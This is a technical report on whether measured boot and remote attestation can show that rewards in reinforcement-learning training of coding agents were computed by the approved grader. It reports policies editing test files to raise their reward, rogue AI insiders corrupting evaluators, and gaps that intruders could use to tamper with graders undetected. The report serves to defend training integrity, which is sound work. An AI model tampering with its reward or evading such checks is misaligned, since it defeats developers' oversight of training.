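# What remote attestation and measured boot can establish about the integrity of reward computation

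## How a reward is computed and who might corrupt it

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a model does, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers use this method to turn language models into agents, systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. Because the reward guides training, anyone who can alter the scoring program, the material it reads or the score it returns can change what the model learns to do.

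In a measured boot, a computer records a fingerprint of each piece of software before starting it. In remote attestation, the computer's hardware signs that record and sends it to someone elsewhere, who can check which software the machine started. Applied to training, these two computer security techniques could give that person some evidence that the right scoring program was running. The value of that evidence depends on how the reward is computed and who is trying to corrupt it.

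### From task to weight update

In a coding task, for example, a model might receive a repository with a faulty date parser and a request to fix it. When the model finishes, a grader runs 20 tests that the model has never seen. The grader is the program that turns an agent's work into a reward, and here it returns 1 if all 20 tests pass and 0 otherwise.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for training coding agents. The training software draws a task and starts a fresh sandbox, an isolated working area that holds the repository. The policy, meaning the model being trained, opens files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes or exhausts its budget. The record of one attempt is called a rollout. In one run, an average attempt took about 15 minutes, including 36 seconds of grading. The grader checks only the state in which the policy left the repository,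 and it returns a single 0 or 1, which is the only feedback on the attempt.

A grader can be short. The one printed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about 25 lines long. It writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary directory, runs a standard testing tool with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the tool exits without an error. According to a comment in the code, a production system needs a hardened sandbox and a security review. All-or-nothing scoring is the convention, according to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), which compares it with rewarding the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests would earn 0.95 under fractional scoring but 0 under all-or-nothing scoring, so weakening one test can raise an all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1.

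When work has no such tests, developers often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to do the scoring. A reward model is also a grader, but its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which nobody can read as they would read 25 lines of code. Coding projects use both kinds of grader, as the survey of earlier work in *CodeMidas* (2026) shows, and some combine them. Many papers call any grader a "verifier", which is confusing here because in attestation that word means the party that judges a machine's evidence.

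The last step is the weight update. A common method collects a group of rollouts of the same task and compares them with each other. If rollout $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\mathrm{std}(r)$ its standard deviation, and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, as *Ockhamareto* (2026) puts it in its account of the method.

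Suppose the policy attempts the date parser eight times and succeeds twice. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If someone changes one failure's reward from 0 to 1, the advantages of all eight rollouts change. The altered rollout rises to +1.29, so training reinforces a broken fix. The two real successes fall to +1.29, and the five remaining failures fall to −0.77.

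If a corrupted grader returns 1 for everything, every advantage in the group is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. An attacker who wants to teach the model a particular behaviour has to reward that behaviour and leave the other rewards alone. This selective corruption is also harder to spot in a chart of average reward.

### Where the reward can go wrong

A training run has reward integrity if the reward it uses equals $G(s)$, where the function $G$ is the intended grader and $s$ is the true final state of the repository, as the policy left it. A run can lose this property in several places.

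The most obvious target is the grader's code, which in the running example includes the 20 tests. Someone could also change the settings or, for a reward model, the weights. Settings are easy to overlook. If someone cut the textbook grader's time limit from three seconds to a hundredth of a second, it would fail every correct program even though its logic hadn't changed. Too little processor time could produce the same zeros without any change to the logic or the time limit.

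The inputs to the reward computation can also be wrong. The grader may read a repository that differs from the one the policy left behind, or the training software may attach the reward to the wrong record of what the policy wrote. Du and colleagues found the second problem hard to avoid even without an attacker, because the software that surrounds an agent compresses and rewrites its history between turns. They therefore capture the policy's output as it is generated instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

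The grader's output passes through a buffer before it reaches the update. Someone could change the reward on the way, or leave it alone and discard the rollout. LEGO-RL gives zero weight to rollouts that ended in an infrastructure failure, such as a sandbox that would not start. This filter removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the agent software. The filter is sensible, but somebody could also use it to discard successful rollouts without falsifying any rewards, and a few extra exclusions might well go unnoticed among the legitimate ones.

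The remaining problem is the choice of what to measure, $G$ itself, which can be flawed without any tampering. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how incomplete tests let a policy earn full credit without doing the task. Du and colleagues found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader applied the reference solution itself, so the reward did not depend on the policy's work.

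*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction. It separates tampering with the reward program or its output from tampering with its inputs, and distinguishes both from "gaming", where an agent exploits a badly chosen measure that is working as written. Reward integrity in the sense above rules out tampering but permits gaming. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) defines reward integrity more strictly, requiring every requirement of the task, including how the agent did the work, to be checked against evidence that the agent cannot write. The narrower sense is more useful for judging hardware evidence, because a machine can report which grader it ran but not whether the grader was any good.

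Even for integrity in the narrow sense, someone must specify which grader is intended, and the intended grader can change during a run. Lu and colleagues patch their graders while training continues, whenever the policy finds a loophole. Anyone checking such a run needs a list of approved grader versions and the dates each applied.

### Three adversaries

The first adversary is the policy. It can use only the files, commands and network access that the task provides in its sandbox, unless the sandbox fails to contain it. It can learn to corrupt the reward without any intent to cheat. If editing a test file raises the reward, the training update makes such edits more likely, and Du and colleagues found policies editing test files. Developers therefore keep the tests away from the agent or, as in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), restore the original tests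 before grading.

The second is an intruder or insider who controls the host, the machine that runs the grader. Anyone with administrator rights on an ordinary server can read and rewrite any file, the memory of any running program and any message before it is sent. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes a public case of roughly this kind, in which ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with its model training. Posts on Chinese social media described injected code and up to $10 million of damage; the company called the rumoured scale "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models were unaffected. The report doesn't mention rewards, but someone who can inject code into a training cluster can probably reach a grader on it. Insiders start with legitimate access, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)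 Final Report* (2026) notes in discussing the same sort of incident, so they don't have to break in, which is the hardest part for an outsider.

The insider may also be an AI system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists poisoning reinforcement learning environments and corrupting training code or AI-based evaluators among the harms that a rogue human or a rogue model could do inside a company. This section groups adversaries by what they can access, so a model with administrator rights on the grading host belongs with the intruder, even if it is a copy of the policy.

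An insider might corrupt the reward instead of editing the weights directly, in part because edits to weights are easier to notice. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors and loyalties in models, notes that developers save snapshots throughout training and record the error at each, so a sudden degradation stands out. A corrupted reward works through ordinary training updates and need not cause any sudden change. The report also says that data for the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning usually happens, is likely vetted less than the text scraped for the first stage, and that companies may underestimate the threat from insiders at those later stages.

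The third adversary is the developer itself, which matters when an outside party, perhaps a regulator or a customer, wants proof of how the company trained a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such parties could use verifiable training records to check whether a developer trained a model to follow a particular published specification, but calls the method for doing so an open problem. *Training Witnesses* (2026) models the dishonest developer as a trainer who fully controls the training script, data, memory and storage but cannot break standard cryptography. This understates a real developer's power, because the paper's trainer has only user-level control, while a real developer also installs the operating system and can physically open the machine.

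| Point of corruption | Policy | Intruder or insider on the host | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's code and tests | Only if they sit inside the sandbox, or it leaks | Yes | Yes, and it wrote them |
| Reward model's weights and settings | Only through a leak | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs | Yes: it produces the files that the grader reads | Yes | Yes |
| Output on its way to the update | Only through a leak | Yes, on any machine it controls | Yes |
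| Choice of what to measure | Can exploit it, cannot set it | Only by getting a change approved | Yes |

A defence against one adversary can be worthless against another. Ghosh's system signs a record of everything the agent does and keeps the signing key in a separate container that the agent cannot reach. This is a good defence against the policy, but an administrator of the machine running the containers could presumably read the key, and the developer created it. Hardware that also shuts out the administrator is a different and more expensive kind of protection.

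### Hashes, signatures, certificate chains and nonces

Nearly all the evidence that a machine can offer about its software rests on four cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length value, the hash, which is 256 bits long with the common function SHA-256. Changing a single character of one test in the grader produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists the security properties of these functions, two of which apply to the adversaries above. An intruder who wants to pass off a doctored grader as the approved one must find a second file that matches a hash already on record. A developer has an easier task, because it can prepare both an innocent grader and a doctored one and look for any pair with the same hash. For SHA-256, the intruder's search takes close to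 2<sup>256</sup> attempts for a short file and the developer's takes about 2<sup>128</sup>, so both are infeasible. For the older SHA-1, the developer's search takes fewer than 2<sup>80</sup> attempts, and NIST has disallowed that function for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

A digital signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. As NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out, the signer's software usually hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. If the grading machine signs "task 4117, rollout 3, reward 0" and someone on the network changes the 0 to a 1, the check fails. The check would still pass if 0 were the wrong reward to begin with, because it shows only that something holding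 the private key signed that message.

The checker still needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device, and a certificate chain links several of them. Under NIST's definition of *certification path*, the chain begins with a certificate that the checker can verify using a "trust anchor", a key it already trusts, and ends with the party in question. For example, a chip maker's master key signs a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory's key signs one for the key inside a particular processor. A remote checker that knows only the chip maker's public key can then recognise that processor's signature. However, a dishonest or careless chip maker could certify a fake.

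The fourth tool is a nonce, which NIST's *nonce* entry describes as a random or non-repeating value that guards against replays. It is needed because signatures do not expire by themselves. Suppose a host runs the approved grader on Monday and obtains a signed statement that it did. On Tuesday its administrator swaps the grader and sends Monday's statement again, with a signature that is still valid. To detect this, the checker sends a fresh random number on Tuesday and accepts only a signed statement that contains it. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, puts a nonce into attestation evidence so that the checker can tell that the machine produced the evidence for the present request.

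All four tools protect integrity, which is different from confidentiality. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and confidentiality as preserving restrictions on who may see it. A company could publish its grader and still prove that nobody had altered it, and an intruder could weaken one of the 20 tests even if all of them stayed secret.

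The integrity of a reward depends partly on secrecy, though. If the hidden tests leak to the policy, it can write a program that recognises those 20 cases and handles no others. The grader's hash will still match and the signature will still verify, but the reward of 1 will be little evidence that the program works. If the private key leaks, whoever has it can sign any reward they like.

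## Measured boot: how a machine records the software it starts

A hash of the grader is useful only if trustworthy software computed it on the machine that did the grading. The grader can't hash itself, because a doctored grader could return the approved program's hash. The operating system could do the hashing, but an intruder with administrator rights may have doctored that too, and the same doubt applies to whatever started the operating system. Measured boot therefore starts with a small piece of code that is very hard to change, and each stage hashes the next one before running it.

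### From power-on to the grader

When a server powers on, its processor starts executing instructions at a fixed location in memory that ordinary software cannot rewrite. This first code hashes the firmware, the built-in software that prepares memory and devices. It sends the hash to the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a chip or firmware component that stores such hashes and signs them, and only then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, a small program that finds the operating system on disk, and the boot loader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. A measurement is a hash of code or data, computed before the machine uses it. Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, reduce every step to measuring the next piece of code, sending the measurement to the TPM, and launching the code.

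The order of the three actions matters because a malicious boot loader that ran before the firmware hashed it could put a clean copy in its own place.

On the machine that grades the date parser, the complete chain would run from the first code that runs at startup through the firmware, boot loader and kernel to the Python interpreter, the grader and its 20 tests. The standard boot measurements end at about the kernel. To cover the rest, the kernel has to hash files while the machine runs.

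Some components of this scheme, called roots of trust, have to be assumed sound because their misbehaviour would not show up in the evidence. The root of trust for measurement takes the first hash, and in practice is the processor running that first code. The root of trust for storage keeps the measurements where other software cannot rewrite them, and the root of trust for reporting signs them for someone outside. A TPM stores and reports measurements but, as Segall points out in *TPM 101*, does not take them. The chip cannot read the machine's disk or memory. If the first code sent it the hash of the approved firmware and then started something else, the TPM would still store and sign the false value.

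Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) point out in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* that without a trustworthy first measurement, the validity of the entire chain is in question. An intruder who arrives over the network usually can't reach the first code that runs. But a developer that owns the machine can open it and replace the chip that holds that code, so an outside party also has to trust whoever built and installed the hardware. Rented machines add another difficulty, because a virtual machine often has only a virtual TPM. This is a program that typically runs in the hypervisor, the software that hosts virtual machines (Intel, *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs*, 2024). Whoever controls the hypervisor may then also control the storage and reporting of measurements.

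### The extend rule

A typical TPM has 24 platform configuration registers, or PCRs. One boot can produce far more measurements than that, so each register holds a running hash of everything that software has sent to it. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which makes the TPM compute

$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

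where $m$ is the new measurement, $\|$ joins two values end to end, and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. The registers that record an ordinary boot return to their starting value, normally zero, only when the machine restarts.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Let the register $p$ start at 0, and replace the hash with

$$f(p, m) = (31p + m) \bmod 97.$$

Suppose the boot loader's measurement is 12, the kernel's is 45 and the grader's is 7. The register goes from 0 to 12, then to (31 × 12 + 45) mod 97 = 29, and then to (31 × 29 + 7) mod 97 = 33. The same measurements in the order 45, 12, 7 take it to 45, then 49, then 71. The final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as their values.

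The toy function is not secure. Suppose an intruder has installed a doctored grader whose measurement is 20. The kernel extends the register before the grader starts, which moves the register from 29 to 46 instead of 33. With school algebra, the intruder can work out that extending the register once more, with 62, brings it to 33, because (31 × 46 + 62) mod 97 = 33. The intruder can then hand over a list that reads 12, 45, 7, and the register will match it.

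A real hash function prevents this. To repair a SHA-256 register, the intruder would need a measurement $m$ for which $H(\mathrm{PCR} \,\|\, m)$ equals one particular 256-bit value. The intruder can't solve for $m$ algebraically, and guessing it is as infeasible as finding a second file that matches a known hash.

This is why a later stage cannot erase an earlier entry. By the time the doctored grader runs, the register already depends on its hash, and every further extension builds on that value. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) note in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* that once a malicious component has control, it is too late for it to hide its fingerprint.

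A malicious stage can still falsify the record of whatever comes after it. A doctored kernel will appear in the record, but it can then send the TPM the hash of the approved grader while running a different one. Anyone reading the record has to start at the beginning and stop trusting entries after the first piece of software they do not accept.

Restarting the machine wipes the record. An intruder could run an altered grader, reboot into approved software and then present registers that record only the approved software. Sailer and colleagues describe a fast version of this attack, in which a machine passes checks before and after a transaction but is compromised and rebooted in between. Their remedy uses a counter inside the TPM that can only increase. The firmware raises the counter at each restart and the kernel enters its value in the record, so records from before and after a reboot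 no longer match.

### The event log and the registers

You can't tell from a register value of 33 which programs ran, so the machine also keeps an event log, which lists the measurements in order and describes each one. The log sits in ordinary memory or on disk, where an administrator can edit it. *TPM Event Log*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, quotes the principle that such logs are "not trusted on their own" and that the registers are used to validate them.

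The checker validates a log by replaying it. It starts with the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each listed measurement in turn, and compares the result with the register value that the TPM has signed. The toy log 12, 45, 7 replays to 33. If someone deletes the kernel's entry, the replay gives 88, and the mismatch reveals the edit but not which entry is missing.

After a successful replay, the checker can judge each log entry separately, which is more practical than requiring one exact register value. Intel points out that some measurements change at every boot or differ between identically configured machines, and that a checker can't tell from the register value alone why it doesn't match. With the log, the checker can require one particular setting and ignore the rest.

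Measurements of different kinds of software go into different registers, so that updating one kind does not change the values for the others. The table draws on Fedorkow and colleagues and on the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists how Linux software uses the registers.

| Register | Contents on a Linux machine | A change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core firmware code | A firmware update |
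| 1 | Firmware settings and hardware data | New memory or a new processor |
| 2 and 3 | Code and data of add-in devices | A card with its own start-up code |
| 4 and 5 | Boot loader; disk partition table | A new boot loader; a new partition |
| 7 | Secure boot state and certificates | Switching secure boot off |
| 8 and 9 | With the GRUB boot loader: its commands and the kernel's options; the files it reads, including the kernel | A different kernel or a changed option |
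| 10 | Files that the running kernel measures | A program that has not run since the restart |
| 11 and 12 | With systemd's boot software: the kernel image; the kernel's options | A different kernel image or a changed option |

On a conventionally installed machine, a measurement of the grader can appear only in register 10, so registers 0 to 9 could all hold the expected values even if the machine runs a grader that returns 1 for everything.

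### Refusing code and recording it

Measured boot records the software a machine starts but doesn't prevent any of it from running. Secure boot, which is often confused with it, has each stage check the next against a set of approved keys or hashes and halt if the check fails. If an intruder installs a modified kernel, a machine with secure boot should refuse to start it, while a machine with measured boot alone will start it and go on to grade rollouts, but with an unexpected value in one of its registers.

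Recording software is probably weaker protection than secure boot for an operator who only wants to keep intruders out, but it is more useful to people checking the machine from elsewhere. Sailer and colleagues note that secure boot by itself gives a remote party no evidence of what happened, and that it enforces only the local machine's idea of acceptable software. Different checkers may also disagree about what is acceptable. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a device that starts from a removable drive, which one administrator would treat as a security violation and another as an authorised repair.

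The difference between secure boot and measured boot matters most when the developer is the suspect. A developer can usually add its own key to the approved set, sign a doctored kernel with it and pass secure boot. But the new key changes register 7, and the doctored kernel changes register 9 or 11. A machine can run both mechanisms, so that secure boot blocks an intruder's kernel and the measurements let an outsider check which keys secure boot accepts.

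### Measuring programs after the boot

The firmware, boot loader and kernel each start once, in a fixed order, so a vendor can publish the register values that a correct boot should produce. Other programs start in whatever order users and schedulers launch them. A different order gives a different final value, as the toy example showed, so nobody can publish one correct value for a busy server.

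Sailer and colleagues at IBM solved this with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which keeps an ordered list of individual measurements in the Linux kernel and uses a PCR only to protect the list. Before loading a program or library into memory as executable code, the kernel hashes the file, unless it has not changed since its last measurement. If the hash is new, the kernel adds it to the list and extends the PCR before letting the code load. IMA also measures kernel modules, which are pieces of code that the kernel loads into itself, but only after they are in memory.

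The list was short. A typical web server accumulated about 250 entries. One author's workstation, used for writing the paper, compiling programs and browsing, stayed below 500, and a standard desktop system reached 500 to 600 after a week. Measurement also added little overhead. Recording a new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent extending the TPM. But more than 99.9% of the kernel's measurement calls were for files it had already measured, and each of those took 0.08 microseconds.

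To test detection, the researchers attacked their own machine with a rootkit, a package that replaces system programs with disguised versions. The original logging program was entry 110 in the list. After the attack, a second program with the same name but a different hash appeared at entry 525. The system recorded the replacement, so a checker could find it, but did not prevent it.

The design also handles cases where the kernel cannot measure reliably, such as when one process writes to a configuration file that another has just measured and is still reading. The kernel then extends the register with a random number and discards it. After that, replaying any list will fail to reproduce the register's value, so the machine cannot pass a check until it restarts.

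All of this depends on assumptions that Sailer and colleagues state. They assume that the TPM works as specified and is installed correctly, and that nobody attacks the hardware directly. They do not address devices that overwrite the kernel's memory by bypassing the processor. They also assume that measuring code is enough to describe its behaviour, which is a large assumption for a grader whose result depends on test files.

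Linux now includes a version of IMA, and its logs have grown. According to *IMA Event Log* in the IMA documentation, a log from before the operating system starts may hold 50 events, while a reasonable IMA configuration produces about 5,000 at boot and may reach 100,000 over time. The kernel writes each log entry before it extends the register, so a log may contain a few entries that the signed register value does not yet cover. A checker should replay the log until the result matches the signed value and discard the remaining entries. One of the two methods for filling a SHA-256 register pads a SHA-1 hash with zeros, so a checker who has ruled out SHA-1 needs to know which method a machine uses.

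### Changes that leave no trace

IMA's measurement policy is the set of rules that determines what it records. (It is unrelated to the policy in reinforcement learning, which this report calls "the model".) *IMA Policy*, part of the IMA documentation, lists what the built-in "tcb" policy covers, which is executed programs, files mapped into memory as executable code, kernel modules, and files that root, the administrator account, opens for reading.

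Suppose the grading service runs the 25-line textbook grader under an ordinary account, which is sensible because the grader executes a program that the model wrote. The log will include the Python interpreter. It may not include the grader, because the interpreter opens it as ordinary data, and it will not include the 20 test files. An intruder could therefore delete one assertion from test 14 without changing the log or register 10.

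Sailer and colleagues had the same problem with shell scripts and modified the shell to have the kernel measure each script before it ran. They expected other interpreters to need similar changes. Running the grader as root would get its files logged without such changes, but the model's program would also run as root unless the grader dropped its root privileges before the tests began.

A custom rule that measures every file the grading account reads would be better. The checker has to know which rules applied, since a machine with lax rules produces a short log with nothing suspicious in it. On Linux, an operator can select the built-in rules with an option on the kernel's command line, and that line is measured into register 8 or 12, so the checker can inspect at least this choice.

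Some settings are not stored in a file. If the grader read its time limit from an environment variable, a value that a program inherits when it starts, someone could shorten the limit until correct programs failed, and IMA would have no file to hash. Command-line options cause a related problem. Sailer and colleagues describe a web server whose approved configuration file is unchanged, but a command-line option makes the server use a different file. An option could likewise point the grader to a second directory of easier tests, so the approved tests' hash in a log would not establish that the grader used them.

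A reward model's weights almost entirely determine its scores, but the "tcb" rules do not measure them unless root opens the file. Hashing the weights takes a tolerable amount of time. The 2004 system hashed about 80 megabytes per second, so a 16-gigabyte file would have taken around 200 seconds, and current servers are much faster. Shared storage is a harder problem. Sailer and colleagues could not reliably measure a file on a network drive unless the local system first made a complete, protected copy, because another machine may change the original after the hash. A cluster that reads its weights from shared storage would need such a copy on every grading machine.

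IMA leaves another gap because, in the 2004 design, the kernel records a given file's contents only once per boot, however often programs load it. The list therefore shows that a grader ran at some time since the restart, but not when, how often or on which rollouts. This matters for runs like those of Lu and colleagues, in which graders receive patches during training. If version 1 had a loophole and version 2 closed it, the list would contain both. The kernel would not add an entry if an insider then switched back to version 1.

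An operator could avoid several of these problems by packing the interpreter, the grader and the tests into the image that the machine boots. The UAPI Group's registry shows that systemd's boot software measures the whole kernel image, including any initial file system inside it, into register 11. One published hash would then cover all 20 tests. However, every patch to the grader would require a new image and a restart, and environment variables set later would still not be measured.

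Even a perfect list of files describes them only as they were when they were loaded. Asokan and Paverd note that measuring programs at load time cannot capture attacks on them while they run, and Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of memory outside their scheme. An administrator with a debugger could wait until the kernel has hashed the approved grader, then change the stored result from 0 to 1 in the running process without changing the log or the register. An outsider who takes over the program through a bug can do the same.

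### Starting a new chain on a running machine

The chain described so far has a static root of trust. It begins when the machine restarts and includes everything loaded since then, even firmware and drivers that have nothing to do with grading. Some processors also support a dynamic root of trust, which begins a new chain without a restart.

*Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) explains how this works on AMD processors, using the SKINIT instruction (Intel's equivalent is SENTER). Software gives the processor a block of code of at most 64 kilobytes. The processor turns off interrupts and debugging and prevents other devices from accessing that memory. It then resets registers 17 to 23 to zero, has the TPM hash the block into register 17, and jumps to the code. A normal restart sets these registers to −1 instead of zero, and only the processor can reset register 17, so software cannot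 imitate a genuine launch by extending the register.

Flicker uses this instruction to suspend the operating system, run one small piece of code and then resume the system. The code relies on as few as 250 additional lines of trusted software. It stays isolated even if the firmware, the operating system and attached devices are malicious, but not if an attacker can monitor the connection between processor and memory. Because no other software runs between the hash and the result, none can alter the code, which prevents the debugger attack. Flicker can also include the code's inputs and outputs in the evidence.

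A grader would be hard to run this way, however, because the code in the block has no operating system beneath it, and therefore no file system, Python or testing tool. The rest of the machine also stops while the block runs, and grading took 36 seconds on average in the run that Du and colleagues report. A small program that turns 20 test results into a 0 or a 1 would fit easily, but the results would still come from the ordinary operating system, where an intruder could have changed them first.

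AMD and Intel designed the instruction to launch larger software, such as a hypervisor that could host a complete grading environment. This takes the firmware and boot loader out of the chain. But McCune and colleagues estimated that the Xen hypervisor alone would have added almost 50,000 lines of trusted code in 2008. Running Python on top of it would also require an operating system, which would bring back the long list of files to measure.

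## Attestation: how a distant party checks the record

The record of a measured boot is stored on the machine that booted, so a distant party has to get it through that machine's software, which an intruder may control. In remote attestation, the TPM therefore signs the register values with a private key that software cannot extract from the chip. The machine's software can still withhold the signed values, but it can't change them without invalidating the signature.

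### One exchange, step by step

*Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, an IETF draft (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual exchange, called challenge-response. The attester is the machine that gives evidence, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party acts on the judgement. In the toy boot described earlier, measurements of 12, 45 and 7 took the register to 33. A check of that machine would go as follows.

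1. The verifier picks a nonce that nobody could guess, say 5821, and sends it to the grading machine. It can also ask for particular measurements and ignore the rest.
2. Software on the machine hands the nonce to the TPM, which signs it together with the register value of 33. This signed statement is a quote.
3. The machine returns the quote and the event log. The verifier also needs the certificate for the TPM's key, which the machine can send along.
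4. The verifier follows the certificate chain to a chip maker's key that it already trusts, checks the signature, and confirms that the quote contains 5821.
5. The verifier replays the log, confirms that it produces 33, and compares each entry with a reference value, which is the measurement that approved software should produce.

The verifier then sends its result to the relying party. In a training run, the relying party could be the training software, which decides whether to use the machine's rewards.

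Suppose an intruder has installed a doctored grader whose measurement is 20, so the register stands at 46. An accurate log of 12, 45, 20 replays to 46, but 20 is not among the reference values. If the intruder edits the log to read 12, 45, 7, it replays to 33 and no longer matches the register. Changing the 46 in the quote breaks the signature. A false quote signed with the intruder's own key lacks the chip maker's certificate, and a quote saved from before the break-in contains an old nonce. None of these checks would detect that a genuine quote came from a different machine.

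The nonce shows when the TPM signed the values but not when the machine measured the software. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) warns that a machine may have generated the values long before it signed them. A quote signed today could describe a grader that the kernel hashed three weeks ago. The machine's state can also change immediately after the signature.

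### Who judges the grader

RFC 9334 defines four more roles. Two belong to the administrators who set the rules that the verifier and the relying party apply. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to produce sound evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the approved measurements. Who should fill the main roles depends on the adversary.

| Role | Developer guarding against an intruder | Regulator checking a developer |
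|---|---|---|
| Attester | Grading machine | Grading machine, which the developer owns |
| Endorser | Chip maker | Chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Team that builds the grader | Independent reviewer |
| Verifier | Service run by the security team | Regulator, or an auditor it appoints |
| Relying party | Training software | Regulator |

One organisation can hold several roles. In an ordinary training run, the developer would probably hold all of them except endorser. That is reasonable when the developer is looking for intruders, but it gives a regulator very little assurance and leaves an opening for insiders. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who can modify the reference values or the rules for judging evidence has compromised the whole process. An insider who can add one hash to the approved list doesn't need to forge anything, so the people who administer the grading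 machines shouldn't also administer the verifier. The relying party can first ask the verifier to attest to its own software, but then somebody has to judge that evidence too.

RFC 9334 describes two ways to route the messages. In the passport pattern, the grading machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the training software. In the background-check pattern, the grading machine sends its evidence to the training software, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer.

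Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, consider the background check essential where freshness matters most, and the passport better for performance and when the verifier is offline. A passport would suit a large grading cluster, but someone has to decide how long it stays valid. Suppose it is valid for an hour, and an insider swaps the grader five minutes after the verifier issues the passport. Du and colleagues report a run in which each grading took 36 seconds on average. At that rate, a process that grades one rollout at a time could return about 90 corrupt rewards before the passport expires.

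The background check narrows that gap but makes training wait for the verifier. It also shows the verifier which machines are in use and when, as Mihalcea and colleagues point out. A developer may not want a regulator's auditor to see its training schedule in real time.

### When a grader fails the check

Under RFC 9334, the relying party distrusts a machine by default and allows it to act only after receiving a satisfactory attestation result. The draft by Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues treats the response to a failed check as out of scope, so a developer has to write its own rule for training.

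Giving the affected rollouts a reward of zero would be a bad rule. Suppose the failing machine graded one of the two correct fixes among the eight attempts at the date parser. Setting that reward to 0 gives the correct fix an advantage of about −0.38, so training makes it less likely. Dropping the rollout avoids this, but an intruder could then discard successes by running one unlisted program on a machine each time the machine graded a successful rollout, which would make it fail its next check.

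Regrading the work on a machine that passes attestation is probably the best option. Du and colleagues' grader uses only the final state of the repository, so a training system that keeps a safe copy of that state can replace a doubtful reward in 36 seconds, while a new attempt would take about 15 minutes.

A failed check also casts doubt on every reward the machine has returned since it last passed. If training has already used those rewards, regrading comes too late, and the developer may have to return to an earlier snapshot of the model. The developer can choose the snapshot accurately only if it recorded which machine produced each reward.

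If training continues when the verifier is unreachable, an intruder can avoid the check by blocking network traffic, which is much easier than forging a quote. Stopping lets the same intruder halt the run, but it seems the better choice where reward integrity is the priority, since a halted run is obvious and a corrupted one may not be. However, a kernel update that nobody added to the reference values fails the check in the same way as an attack, and staff who see such failures every week may start to let runs continue without investigating.

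### Five principles applied to a grader

Coker, Guttman and colleagues (2008), in *Attestation*, set out five principles for attestation systems but accept that real systems may satisfy some only partly. A grader on an ordinary Linux server with measured boot and IMA does not fully satisfy any of the five.

**Fresh information.** Evidence should reflect the running system, not just the files on its disk. IMA hashes files when they are loaded, so it misses later changes in memory. Coker and colleagues want a remote party to be able to trigger a new measurement, whereas a nonce triggers only a new signature.

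**Comprehensive information.** Measurement tools should be able to read the system's full internal state and interpret its structure. Hashing all of memory is not enough, because a program's memory changes as it runs. Coker and colleagues give the example of CoPilot, an add-in card that detects changes by hashing parts of the Linux kernel's memory, but the hashes don't reveal what a change means. To be useful for the date-parser grader, a tool would have to locate the time limit and test results in the Python process's memory.

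**Constrained disclosure.** The machine's owner should control who receives which measurements. This conflicts with the previous principle, and IMA makes the conflict worse. To replay the list against register 10, the verifier needs the hash of every entry, including entries for programs unrelated to grading. The list may also show that the machine runs software with a known security hole. Coker and colleagues suggest an attestation proxy, a specialist that both sides partly trust. The proxy receives the full evidence and passes on only its conclusions. An audit firm could do this for a developer and a regulator.

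Attestations should have a clear meaning, so that a verifier can combine several and draw valid conclusions. The grader's entry in the IMA list shows only that the kernel loaded the file, but a regulator could easily misread it as proof that this file computed the rewards. To follow a reward to the weight update, the regulator would also have to combine evidence from the grading machine with evidence from the training machine, and both sets of evidence would have to identify the run the same way.

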